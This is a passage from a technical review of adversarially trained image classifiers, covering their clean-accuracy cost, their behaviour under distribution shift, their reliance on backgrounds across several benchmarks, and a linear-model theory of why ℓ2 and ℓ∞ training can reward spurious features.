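There is limited evidence that a lack of training data explains the lower clean accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers. In the artificial task, the conflict between accuracy and robustness lies in the data distribution itself, so it persists even with infinitely many examples. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on few real pictures, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, but the standard model overtook the robust ones as the training set grew. Croce and colleagues found that extra data eases the trade-off on CIFAR-10, yet every highly robust model in their collection still had noticeably lower clean accuracy than standard models. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), more training samples lowered a transformer's error on both clean and attacked pictures from three datasets,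 including Tiny ImageNet. A standard model would also improve with more data, so this result does not establish that the gap closes.

A deeper version of the objection is that people recognise objects accurately and do not notice such small pixel changes, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist. The artificial task rules one out by construction. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. Even if a perfect classifier exists, they argue, current networks may still depend on brittle features and lose accuracy when adversarial training removes them. This is a reasonable account of present networks, but in making it they give up the claim that robustness must lower accuracy.

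Larger networks help more with pixel robustness than with clean accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes three sizes of adversarially trained XCiT transformers, tested on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Going from 26 million to 104 million weights raised clean accuracy from 74.5% to 75.8%, and accuracy under AutoAttack, the group of four attacks that RobustBench uses, from 43.1% to 49.6%. The type of network can matter more than its size. In *EasyRobust* (2025), a robust version of VGG-13, an early convolutional network, reached 49.1% clean accuracy on ImageNet, while a robust Swin-B, a newer transformer, reached 75.1%. A small transformer also beat a ResNet-50 of similar size by 1.3 points on clean pictures and 4.3 points under attack.

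The strongest objection concerns the choice of budget, because premise 4 depends on it. Suppose each weak feature is twice as informative, with η = 6/√d, and the attacker has a budget of only η/2. The average of the weak features then falls to 3/√d, and a classifier that uses only these features is still right 99.9% of the time. An attack budget that is small compared with the useful features need not reduce accuracy noticeably.

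Results on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, follow this pattern. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained at several budgets, on a scale typical of the ℓ2 norm:

| Training budget | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 79.0% | 79.3% | 77.2% | 74.3% | 69.9% |

Training with a perturbation size of 0.25 did not lower clean accuracy, and it raised accuracy under attacks of that size from 45.9% to 73.6%. Training at 3 lowered clean accuracy by 9 points. The size at which clean accuracy starts to fall varies between networks, and a VGG-16 lost 2.5 points even at 0.25. The accuracy loss from adversarial training therefore means little without the perturbation size, and the sizes usually used are large enough to cause a loss.

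### The cost on ImageNet today

*VanillaBench* compares each of the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench with a standard model of the same architecture. At the ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the robust models average 73.1% clean accuracy, 8.5 points below their counterparts, with individual differences ranging from 20.5 points below to 0.4 points above. The standard accuracies come from each architecture's original training recipe. Newer recipes give higher accuracies, so a fair comparison would probably show a larger gap for some models.

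The loss of clean accuracy in robust models has shrunk in absolute terms. Robust models published in 2019 average 62.6% clean accuracy and those from 2024 average 77.4%, while the best standard model of any kind rose only from 87.5% to 91.0%. Part of the gain comes from better architectures, which also make standard models more accurate. The most robust model on the list, a large Swin transformer, has 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% accuracy under attack.

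As of July 2026, the most recent model on RobustBench dated from 2024, so the evaluations of 2025 and 2026 mostly retest older networks. A Swin-B tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* had 79.1% clean accuracy and 53.1% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was similar to that of the large Swin, but it was less robust to pixel changes. With a sample of 1,000 pictures, a difference of a point or so in clean accuracy could be chance. Current robust models therefore still start several points behind standard models in clean accuracy, and tests of their fragility still have to allow for that gap.

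### Robust models on naturally different photographs

A natural distribution shift uses unmodified photographs that differ from the training set, so no formula defines the change. ImageNetV2, for example, recreates ImageNet with new photographs in the same 1,000 classes. Among standard models, standard accuracy predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly. The line Taori and colleagues fitted to these models has an R² of 1.00, where 1 means that every model lies on the line.

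Robust models also lie close to the line that standard models follow. On ImageNetV2, the standard ResNet-50 has an effective robustness of −0.8 points, compared with +0.5 for the version trained at 4/255 and +1.4 for the one trained at 8/255. A larger robust network, a ResNeXt-101, has −0.1. Adversarial training mostly moved these models down the line, to the accuracy of a weaker standard model. Of the techniques tested, only training on larger and more varied data improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and the gain on ImageNetV2 was about 2 points at most.

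The robust models did better on video. The researchers took frames from short clips and checked whether a classifier still gave the right answer on the worst of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. Robust models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of clips and 4.9 on another. This is the natural test most like adversarial training, because the classifier must give the same answer on pictures that look almost identical. But the robust ResNet-50s were so much less accurate to begin with that they still scored 8.5 and 0.7 points below the standard ResNet-50 on the worst frames.

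Adversarial training improved accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One robust network was 5.7 points more accurate on it than its standard version, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points. This fits the finding that robust models rely less on texture, which a painting changes most.

Other test sets provide little evidence either way. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and any model with lower clean accuracy than that network scores near chance on it. This includes nearly all robust models, so their low scores are not evidence of fragility.

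Croce and colleagues tested 39 models trained with ℓ∞ budgets and 17 trained with ℓ2 budgets on CIFAR-10 instead. Models with more pixel robustness had higher accuracy on three shifted sets: a recreation of the test set, pictures from a different source, and the corrupted pictures of CIFAR-10-C. On the corrupted pictures, robust models, particularly the ℓ2 ones, clearly beat the standard model. The trend on the other two sets is weaker evidence of a benefit than it looks, because the more robust models often had higher clean accuracy too, and the researchers did not subtract what clean accuracy alone would predict.

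Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, made the same comparison with 706 models, 56 of them trained on ImageNet. Clean accuracy again predicted accuracy on shifted pictures, with an R² above 0.9 for most shifts. The exceptions include ImageNet-A and, among the corruptions, noise, fog and contrast. On ImageNet, a large robust Swin fell from 78.9% on clean pictures to 45.8% on average over corruptions and natural shifts. Models with similar clean accuracy could still differ by about 4 points on this average. A ViT-B fell from 73.0% to 42.4% and an XCiT from 73.8% to 38.1%.

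Pixel robustness also shrinks under distribution shift. The large Swin classified 59.8% of ordinary test pictures correctly under attack, but only 23.6% of shifted ones. For fog on ImageNet, a model with 10 more points of pixel robustness on ordinary pictures had about 1 more point on foggy ones. Li and colleagues fitted their lines to robust models, so their results compare robust models with each other and don't establish whether adversarial training adds fragility compared with standard training.

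*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) took a network that learns to match pictures with text and replaced its layers, one after another, with layers adversarially trained on ImageNet. As the middle and deep layers were replaced, both clean accuracy and pixel robustness fell on pictures of flowers, food and cars. The paper concludes that the deeper layers had overfitted to the kinds of object in ImageNet. Adversarial training on one dataset may therefore harm performance on other datasets more than clean accuracy on the first dataset suggests.

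Of the natural test sets, ObjectNet comes closest to the changes that reportedly cause problems for robust models. It contains photographs of household objects with deliberately varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. On ObjectNet, Taori and colleagues found almost no relation between pixel robustness and effective robustness among models with special training (a correlation of −0.19). But ObjectNet varies all three at once, so a model that did badly on new backgrounds and well on new viewpoints could get an ordinary score.

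## How much robust models rely on the background

A test of the background alone must leave the object unchanged, which ObjectNet does not do. Researchers either paste the object onto a different background, or add noise to the object in one copy of a picture and to the background in another. Both methods need an outline of the object, and errors in the outline make the test less accurate.

### Swapping the background

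Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built ImageNet-9 to measure how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. It groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test pictures in each. They made the mixed pictures as follows:

1. Take a picture, remove the rectangle that contains its object and fill the hole with copies of the remaining background.
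2. Cut the object out of another picture along its outline, using GrabCut, an algorithm that separates foreground from background.
3. Paste the object onto the filled background.

In the set called Mixed-Same, the background comes from a picture of the object's own class. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a class drawn at random. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two:

$$\text{background gap} = acc_{\text{Mixed-Same}} - acc_{\text{Mixed-Rand}}$$

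Comparing the mixed sets with each other instead of with the original photographs removes the effect of the pasting, which is large. A standard ResNet-50 classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly, 82.3% of Mixed-Same, where the background comes from the same class, and 76.3% of Mixed-Rand, where it comes from a random class. Accuracy fell about 14 points with same-class backgrounds and only 6 more with random ones. The 6-point gap slightly understates the effect of a wrong background, because about one in nine random backgrounds comes from the right class.

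| Standard network | ImageNet accuracy | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points | 7.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.2% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 points | 14.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 67.9% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 points | 19.5% |

The relative drop here is the gap divided by the accuracy on Mixed-Same. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but EfficientNet-B0's gap is twice as large. The gap therefore varies a great deal among standard networks, even without adversarial training.

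In general, though, the more accurate standard models lose less accuracy when the background changes, and they also classify better from the background alone. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) found both patterns across 32 standard networks in *Time for a Background Check!*. When they covered the object with a white patch, accuracy was 0.9% for a ResNet-18 and 5.9% for a very large ResNeXt-101. The larger networks also lost less accuracy when a white or textured background replaced the original. Better networks evidently learn more about both the object and its usual surroundings. For the ResNet-18, plain green, yellow and grey backgrounds all lowered accuracy by a similar amount, which suggests that losing the original scene matters more than the colour that replaces it.

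Backgrounds chosen to fool a classifier cause far more errors than random ones. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a standard classifier predict the background's class. This is a worst case over many backgrounds, closer to an attack than to an ordinary change of scene. With random backgrounds, a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes still classified 75.6% of the pictures correctly. The strongest insect background made that network label up to 52% of the other objects "insect". *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) reports that a pairing of object and background that is hard for one classifier is also hard for other classifiers and in other images, so the difficulty does not come only from how one network learned.

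### Noise on the object and noise around it

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, measured the same dependence without moving the object. They collected RIVAL10, about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes such as bird, ship and truck, and paid workers to outline the objects. They then added random noise to only the object or only the background and measured the model's accuracy. If noise on the object lowers accuracy much more than noise on the background, the model depends mainly on the object.

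The raw difference would be misleading, because robust models withstand noise better than standard ones and have less accuracy to lose in either case. The researchers therefore divided it by the largest difference that the model's average accuracy allows. With a_fg for accuracy under noise on the object (the foreground), a_bg for accuracy under noise on the background and ā for the average of the two, relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) is

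$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\,\min(\bar a,\; 1-\bar a)}$$

Suppose a model scores 80% with noise on the background and 60% with noise on the object. Its average is 70%, and two scores with that average can differ by at most 60 points (100% and 40%). The RFS is the actual difference divided by this maximum, 20/60, or 0.33. A model that scores 60% and 40% has the same 20-point difference but an RFS of 0.20, because two scores with its average of 50% can differ by up to 100 points. The RFS ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does.

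Each model in the study went through about 350,000 trials, with some 5,000 test pictures shown at seven noise levels and ten random draws at each level. Adversarially trained ResNets, all trained with ℓ2 budgets, had the lowest RFS of any group, much lower than standard ResNets. Lower accuracy is unlikely to explain this, because every network exceeded 90% on unaltered pictures after the researchers gave it a new final layer for the ten classes and kept its other weights fixed.

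Pixel noise destroys texture, which robust models depend on less, so noise on the object might hurt them less and lower their RFS even if they used the background no more than a standard model does. The same study also included a test without noise, in which the researchers painted the backgrounds grey. Accuracy fell most for the robust ResNets and for SimCLR networks, which learn from unlabelled pictures. Retraining the final layer on the grey-background pictures did not fully restore the robust ResNets' accuracy. Greater use of the background is therefore the more likely explanation for their lower RFS.

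Two other observations complicate the result. Grad-CAM heat maps, which highlight the regions behind a prediction, emphasized the object about equally in every group of models, so they would not have revealed the difference. The budget used in adversarial training also hardly affected RFS, although one would expect a larger budget to have a stronger effect if the attacks make a network rely more on the background.

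### Robust models on five benchmarks

The most direct evidence comes from *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022). The paper compares standard ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 models with 20 robust models trained on ImageNet, one for each architecture at each of ten budgets. The ℓ2 budgets were 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5, and the ℓ∞ budgets were 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

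| Benchmark | What the researchers measured | ℓ2 models | ℓ∞ models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Background gap | larger than the baseline in 9 of 10 | larger in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Accuracy lost on unusual backgrounds | larger in 10 of 10 | larger in 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10 | Relative foreground sensitivity | falls as the budget grows | falls as the budget grows |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Relative core sensitivity | falls as the budget grows | no consistent fall |

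On ImageNet-9, the ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5, above the usual 3, had a relative drop of 18.9%, against 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. Half of the ℓ∞ models were above the baseline and half were below, as one would expect if adversarial training had no effect. Small differences mean little, because with 4,050 pictures in each mixed set, chance can move a measured gap by about a percentage point.

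Waterbirds has two classes, landbirds and waterbirds, and its pictures show cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures and in half of the test pictures. The researchers kept each network's ImageNet weights and trained only a new final layer. The gap, which is the accuracy on birds in their usual setting minus the accuracy on birds in the other one, grew almost steadily with the budget. Since the final layer learns from strongly biased pictures, the test measures how easily that layer can pick up the background from the network's features. A robust network whose features separate land from water well would do badly even if its original ImageNet classifier made little use of the difference.

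On RIVAL10, RFS fell as the budget grew, whereas the earlier study by Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found almost no effect of the budget. Both studies found that robust ResNets score lower than standard ones, and they differ only in how the gap changes with the budget. Mazda Moayeri and Soheil Feizi worked on both, so the results are less independent than results from two separate groups would be.

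Salient ImageNet-1M covers all of ImageNet. Its soft masks mark the regions that contain core features, and relative core sensitivity compares the effect of noise in these regions with the effect of noise elsewhere, as RFS does. The models keep their original 1,000-class final layer. On this dataset, ℓ∞ adversarial training did not make models less sensitive to core regions. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi conjecture that with 1,000 finely divided classes, a smaller pixel change is enough to make a background resemble that of another class. An ℓ∞ attack could then corrupt the background as easily as the object, and in that case their theory predicts no added reliance on the background.

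For ObjectNet, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by its ImageNet accuracy. This ratio was lower for robust models than for standard ones, while the same ratio for noise, blur and digital corruptions stayed roughly constant. They concluded that robust models do worse only when the link between object and setting breaks. But ObjectNet's rotations and viewpoints also change how the object itself looks, so the background may not explain the result. A lower ratio also doesn't prove that a model is fragile. On the invented line used earlier, β(x) = 1.2x − 40, a standard model has a ratio of 0.70 at 80% clean accuracy and 0.53 at 60%. Robust models would show the same fall if they behaved like standard models with lower clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues accounted for this and found almost no relation between pixel robustness and effective robustness on ObjectNet.

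The ℓ2 result extends to other convolutional networks. A Wide ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 had a background gap 50% larger than its standard version did. The researchers also compared one robust and one standard version of each of five more architectures, including VGG-16 and DenseNet-161, at an ℓ2 budget of 3, and reported the same pattern. For the Wide ResNet, however, some ℓ∞ models had smaller gaps than the standard model, which their theory does not explain. Wang, Pan and Wang (*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, 2026) found conditions under which ℓ∞ training reduces the use of a spurious feature, though only for linear models on synthetic data.

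### Lower accuracy as an explanation

Less accurate standard models tend to have larger background gaps, so a robust model could have a large gap simply because it is a weaker classifier. The robust ResNet-50 with the 18.9% relative drop had a clean accuracy of 56.1%, against 75.8% for the standard version. The standard MobileNetV3 in the earlier table, also a weaker classifier with a clean accuracy of 67.9%, had a relative drop of 19.5%, so the robust network did no worse by this measure.

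However, this comparison is between different architectures, and EfficientNet-B0 shows how much architectures can differ. Even the two standard ResNet-50s, one in each study, have different relative drops, 7.3% and 9.7%. A better control would be a ResNet-50 whose standard training stops early, at the robust model's accuracy, like the underfit network that Zhang and Zhu used for their shape tests. A weaker control, using models already tested, would be to compare the standard ResNet-18, which has a clean accuracy of 69.8%, with the ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1, which has 70.4%. If the robust network still had the larger gap, lower accuracy could not be the reason, though the difference in network size could be.

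Lower accuracy probably explains some of the extra background use in ℓ2 models, but not all of it. Each ℓ2 model has an ℓ∞ counterpart with similar clean accuracy, such as 56.1% for an ℓ2 budget of 5 and 54.5% for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If weak classification alone produced large background gaps, the two families should have them about equally often, but nine ℓ2 models and five ℓ∞ models exceeded the baseline. The RIVAL10 result is also evidence against accuracy as the whole explanation, since all those networks classified unaltered pictures well. The evidence for any extra background use in ℓ∞ models is weak.

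### Transformers and newer convolutional networks

The robust models in these two studies all use older convolutional designs. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured 326 ImageNet models, including 11 pairs of standard and adversarially trained networks. Three of the pairs are transformers, six are ConvNeXts (a newer convolutional design), and the other two are a ResNet-50 and a Wide ResNet-50. "Object focus", defined as 1 minus the background gap, averaged 0.94 for the standard models and 0.93 for the robust ones, so the gaps were about 6 and 7 points. The difference was not statistically significant.

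This is the best evidence against a general effect, but it does not contradict the ℓ2 results. Most newer robust networks follow RobustBench's ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet, so the 11 pairs probably test mainly ℓ∞ training, where the 2022 results were already mixed. The averages also come from rounded figures and few models, so the true difference could be anywhere from zero to about two points. Since the robust models averaged 74% clean accuracy, against 82% for their counterparts, an equal gap in points would be a somewhat larger share of their correct answers.

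Some robust models have only a small gap. An adversarially trained ViT-B transformer and a robust ConvNeXt-B each had an object focus of 0.95 and 77% clean accuracy. Both do at least as well on object focus as the average standard model in the comparison.

Other training choices affected the gap more than adversarial training did. Networks that first learned from unlabelled pictures and then received only a new final layer for ImageNet had an object focus of 0.88, against 0.93 for their standard counterparts. Those whose weights had all been trained further on ImageNet scored higher than their standard counterparts, at 0.95 against 0.93. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) also found that transformers pre-trained with methods such as DINOv2, which uses unlabelled pictures, had larger background gaps than standard networks trained only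 on ImageNet.

In a newer test, *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) compared which kinds of background reduce accuracy. They pasted objects from ImageNet onto "abstract" backgrounds (plain white, plain black or random noise) and onto photographs of real scenes and textures. The full set has 434,121 pictures. People also rated how recognisable the cut-out objects in each class are. The table gives accuracy in per cent and, in the last two columns, the points lost on real backgrounds.

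| Network | Unaltered | Abstract | Real | Loss, all classes | Loss, best-rated classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 58.1 | 37.9 | 32.7 | 25.4 | 22.4 |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.8 | 60.9 | 51.5 | 24.3 | 19.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6 | 69.5 | 66.4 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| ViT-L | 81.8 | 70.4 | 63.8 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8 | 79.5 | 75.3 | 9.5 | 4.9 |

Every network did better on abstract backgrounds than on real ones. A plain colour removes the usual scene, while a photograph of another scene can also add features of a wrong class. A test with coloured backgrounds, like the one for the race car, is therefore likely to be milder than a test with swapped photographs. The last column shows how much the results depend on the choice of classes. Averaged over the networks, accuracy on maypoles fell from 98.4% to 10.2% on real backgrounds, but a maypole is hard to tell from any other pole without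 its dancers and village green. Accuracy on some classes improved. For hooks it rose from 35.9% to 67.3% on abstract backgrounds, probably because the original surroundings had made them harder to recognise.

ImageNet-BG reports results for 13 networks, none of them adversarially trained, so it doesn't show whether robust models do worse on plain backgrounds, real ones or both. *ObjectCompose* (2024) uses text-to-image models to generate new surroundings and to change their colour or texture, which should leave fewer visible traces than pasting an object onto a new background. *Corner Cases* (2025) shows that an object's size and position affect how much a model relies on the background, so results for large, centred objects may not carry over to small ones near a border.

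### Backgrounds and resistance to attack

A background can also affect pixel robustness itself. In the white-background experiment from *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, CIFAR-10's cats, the class on which the robust model was weakest, became harder to attack. Of 1,000 attacked cats, the number that the model labelled "dog" fell from 254 to 136, while the number it labelled "airplane" rose from 34 to 76. White was evidently not a neutral background for this model, perhaps because many aeroplane pictures have an empty sky.

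Part of the gain may arise because attacks normally keep pixel values within the permitted range. An attacker can therefore only darken a white background, which halves the range of values available there. A mid-grey background would avoid this problem. The experiment also covers only one class, so it shows that the background can matter under attack but not how often it does.

The same researchers ran a cleaner version of the experiment with handwritten digits. They gave some digits the same background colour in both training and test pictures, and trained a robust model on the training pictures. Under attack, the model mostly confused digits that shared a background, although the shapes of the digits had not changed. This pattern was much weaker on unattacked pictures, and the colours had almost no effect on the accuracy of a standard model.

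An experiment on ImageNet-9 by Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi connects these results to the background gap. They fine-tuned one copy of each network on Mixed-Same and another on Mixed-Rand, then attacked each copy on test pictures of the kind it was fine-tuned on. As expected, the Mixed-Same copies were more accurate, since backgrounds that match the class give extra information about it. In nearly all cases, this advantage was larger under attack than on clean pictures.

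## Why adversarial training can reward use of the background

The objective of adversarial training has no term for backgrounds, so any extra reliance on them must arise indirectly. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi showed one way this can happen in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model predicts a number from a few measurements rather than a class from a photograph, but it keeps the two essential features of the problem. Some inputs determine the answer while others are only correlated with it, and an attacker can change all of the inputs within a budget.

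### The linear model

An input X is a list of m numbers, or features, from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. A covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The quantity to predict is

$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{\text{opt}}\rangle + W$$

The term ⟨X, θ^opt⟩ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its true weight, and W is Gaussian noise with variance σ_w². Only core features have nonzero true weights. Spurious features carry information about Y because they correlate with core features, but they add none beyond what the core features provide.

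The predictor is also a weighted sum, with weights θ. Standard training minimises the average squared error, and with enough data it finds the true weights and ignores the spurious features. Adversarial training minimises the average after an attacker has added the worst change δ within the budget:

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \big(Y - \langle X+\delta,\, \theta\rangle\big)^2\Big]$$

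The maximum has a simple form, which depends on how far the attacker can push the weighted sum ⟨δ, θ⟩. The answer is ε times the dual norm of the weights, written ‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. It depends on what the budget limits:

| Attack norm | What the budget limits | The attacker's best move | Dual norm of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | The total of all changes | Spend everything on the feature with the largest weight | ℓ∞, the largest weight |
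| ℓ2 | The root of the summed squares | Change each feature in proportion to its weight | ℓ2, the length of θ |
| ℓ∞ | The largest single change | Change every feature by the full ε | ℓ1, the sum of all weights, ignoring signs |

The last row is the same sum over many inputs that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain why tiny pixel changes have large effects. With the dual norm, the loss follows in five steps:

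1. Let r = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ be the error on the clean input. The attack turns it into r − ⟨δ, θ⟩. The attacker picks the sign that makes the error larger, so the worst squared error is (|r| + ε‖θ‖_q)².
2. Multiplied out, this is r² + 2ε‖θ‖_q|r| + ε²‖θ‖_q².
3. The error r is a sum of Gaussian variables with mean zero, so it is Gaussian too. Its variance is σ² = (θ − θ^opt)ᵀΣ(θ − θ^opt) + σ_w². The average of r² is σ², and the average of |r| is √(2/π)·σ, or about 0.798σ.
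4. With c₁ = √(2/π), the average loss is σ² + 2c₁εσ‖θ‖_q + ε²‖θ‖_q².
5. Let c₂ = 1 − c₁², and split σ² into c₁²σ² and c₂σ². The first part completes a square with the other two terms:

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma^2 + \big(c_1\sigma + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

Here σ² is the clean error, so minimising the loss involves a trade-off between accuracy and small weights. The true weights minimise σ² but may have a large dual norm, which lets the attacker increase the error more. Other weights can then have a lower adversarial loss, including some that are nonzero on spurious features.

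The result extends earlier work on ℓ2 attacks in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) to every ℓp norm. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) derives the same formula for ℓ2 attacks on Gaussian data. The Gaussian assumption supplies the constant c₁, which *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) identifies as the expected absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable. Step 1 does not need this assumption, and Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) apply it to each data point separately in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*. So the tension between accuracy and small weights exists for any data. Moayeri and colleagues also proved that the loss is convex, so a downhill search cannot get stuck at weights that are only locally best.

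### A worked example

Take one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The true weights are (1, 0), the noise variance is 0.01 and the budget ε is 0.5. For a predictor with weights (a, b), the clean error is

$$\sigma^2 = (a-1)^2 + b^2 + 1.6\,(a-1)\,b + 0.01$$

The true weights have σ² = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and a norm of 1, whichever norm we use, so their loss under attack is 0.01 + 0.080 + 0.25 = 0.340. The weights (0.8, 0.2) have a clean error of 0.04 + 0.04 − 0.064 + 0.01 = 0.026, so σ ≈ 0.161. Their ℓ2 norm is √0.68 ≈ 0.825, so their loss under an ℓ2 attack is 0.026 + 0.106 + 0.170 = 0.302.

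| Weights | Clean error | Loss, ℓ1 attack | Loss, ℓ2 attack | Loss, ℓ∞ attack | Clean error if the correlation flips to −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.010 |
| (0.93, 0) | 0.015 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.015 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.026 | 0.289 | 0.302 | 0.405 | 0.154 |

Against an ℓ2 attacker, moving some weight to the spurious feature raises the clean error by 0.016 but reduces the amount the attack adds from 0.330 to 0.276. Part of that reduction comes from smaller weights, which a predictor can have without the spurious feature. The best core-only weights, (0.93, 0), reduce the loss to 0.322. Shrinking the core weight further soon raises the clean error too much, and it is already 0.05 at (0.8, 0). Adding a weight of 0.2 on the spurious feature lowers it to 0.026, because that feature partly stands in for the core one. The best weights against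 this attacker are about (0.80, 0.15), with a loss of 0.292.

The last column shows the drawback of using the background. If the correlation flips from 0.8 to −0.8, as it might when a car appears on snow instead of asphalt, the clean error of (0.8, 0.2) becomes about six times as large, while core-only predictors are unaffected. Its extra resistance to the ℓ2 attack also disappears, with its loss under attack rising from 0.302 to 0.582, far above that of either core-only predictor.

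### The attacker's dilemma

If a predictor uses only core features, an attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on them. If it also uses spurious features, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget has to divide the perturbation among more features and changes each one less. For example, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 moves the prediction by 0.5 when the predictor has one weight of 1, but by only 0.35 when it has two weights of 0.5. The spurious feature predicts the label less reliably, but it stays unchanged when an attacker perturbs only the core feature.

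Conversely, if the predictor used only spurious features, the attacker would concentrate on those, and the untouched core features would predict the label better. The best defence therefore uses both, and relies proportionally more on the spurious ones as the attacker's budget grows.

An attacker who spreads the usual ℓ2 budget of 3 evenly over an ImageNet photograph can change each pixel value by about 2 brightness steps. If a network used only the object, and the object filled half the picture, the attacker could concentrate the budget on the object and change each of its pixel values by 2.8 steps.

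Moayeri and colleagues checked the argument numerically with two core and three spurious features, and measured the spurious features' share of the squared weights. This share grew with the attack budget under both ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Under ℓ1 attacks it levelled off at the fraction of all features that are spurious, which here is 60%. An ℓ1 attack targets the feature with the largest weight, so the best defence against a strong attack is to make all weights equal, whether the features are core or spurious.

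They also simulated a change of setting by adding random noise to the link between the spurious features and the rest. Before the change, a predictor restricted to core features sometimes had a higher loss than one with access to all features, and sometimes a lower one. But the predictor with access to all features was consistently more vulnerable to the change.

### Why scale matters for ℓ∞ training

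An ℓ∞ budget limits only the largest single change, so the attacker can alter both the core and the spurious feature by the full ε, without having to trade one off against the other. Any weight on the spurious feature therefore gives the attacker another way to increase the loss. As a result, (0.8, 0.2) has a loss of 0.405 under the ℓ∞ attack, well above the 0.340 of the true weights. The best predictor here is (0.93, 0), which ignores the spurious feature.

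That changes if the spurious feature is larger. Suppose a change of units makes all its values three times as large. The classifier can then get the same information from it with a third of the weight, so a change of 0.5 in the feature affects the output only a third as much. Weights of (0.85, 0.03) now give a loss of 0.309 under the ℓ∞ attack, lower than the best core-only loss of 0.322.

In this example, ℓ∞ training uses the spurious feature exactly when the ratio of its scale to the core feature's exceeds 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1.25 here. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the spurious feature must always have the larger scale to be used. The paper's numerical tests are consistent with this: under ℓ∞ attacks, reliance on spurious features rose with both their scale and the attack budget.

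ℓ2 training has no such threshold. Adding a spurious weight of 0.01 to a core weight of 0.93 lengthens θ by only about 0.00005, while the gain in accuracy is proportional to the new weight. A little reliance on any correlated feature therefore pays. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the same weight adds the full 0.01 to the sum that the attacker exploits.

In a photograph, the scale of a feature is roughly how much pixel values must change to alter it. Background colour is a large-scale feature, since changing it takes far more than the usual ℓ∞ budget. The difference between two similar kinds of grass may be a small-scale one. Under the theory, ℓ∞ models can therefore rely more on backgrounds in some datasets but not in others, as the benchmarks found. The theory is hard to use for prediction, though, because there is no agreed way to measure the scale of "background" and "object" in real pictures. The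 frequency explanation is based on the same preference for strong signals over faint ones.

### From regression to deep networks

The theorem is about predicting a number, which is the most obvious gap between it and a photograph classifier. Wang and colleagues studied linear classifiers instead, arguing that an analysis of the loss does not fully describe accuracy. They trained one classifier on clean data, used it to attack the data, and trained a second classifier on the attacked data. The effect on accuracy depended on how easily each feature separated the two classes and how strong the spurious correlation was. If the spurious feature separated the classes more easily and the correlation was severe, training on either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks could lower accuracy on test data without the correlation. If the correlation was moderate, or the core feature separated the classes more easily, training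 on ℓ∞ attacks could raise that accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training, with a new attack at every step, gave the same pattern. However, the data had only two dimensions.

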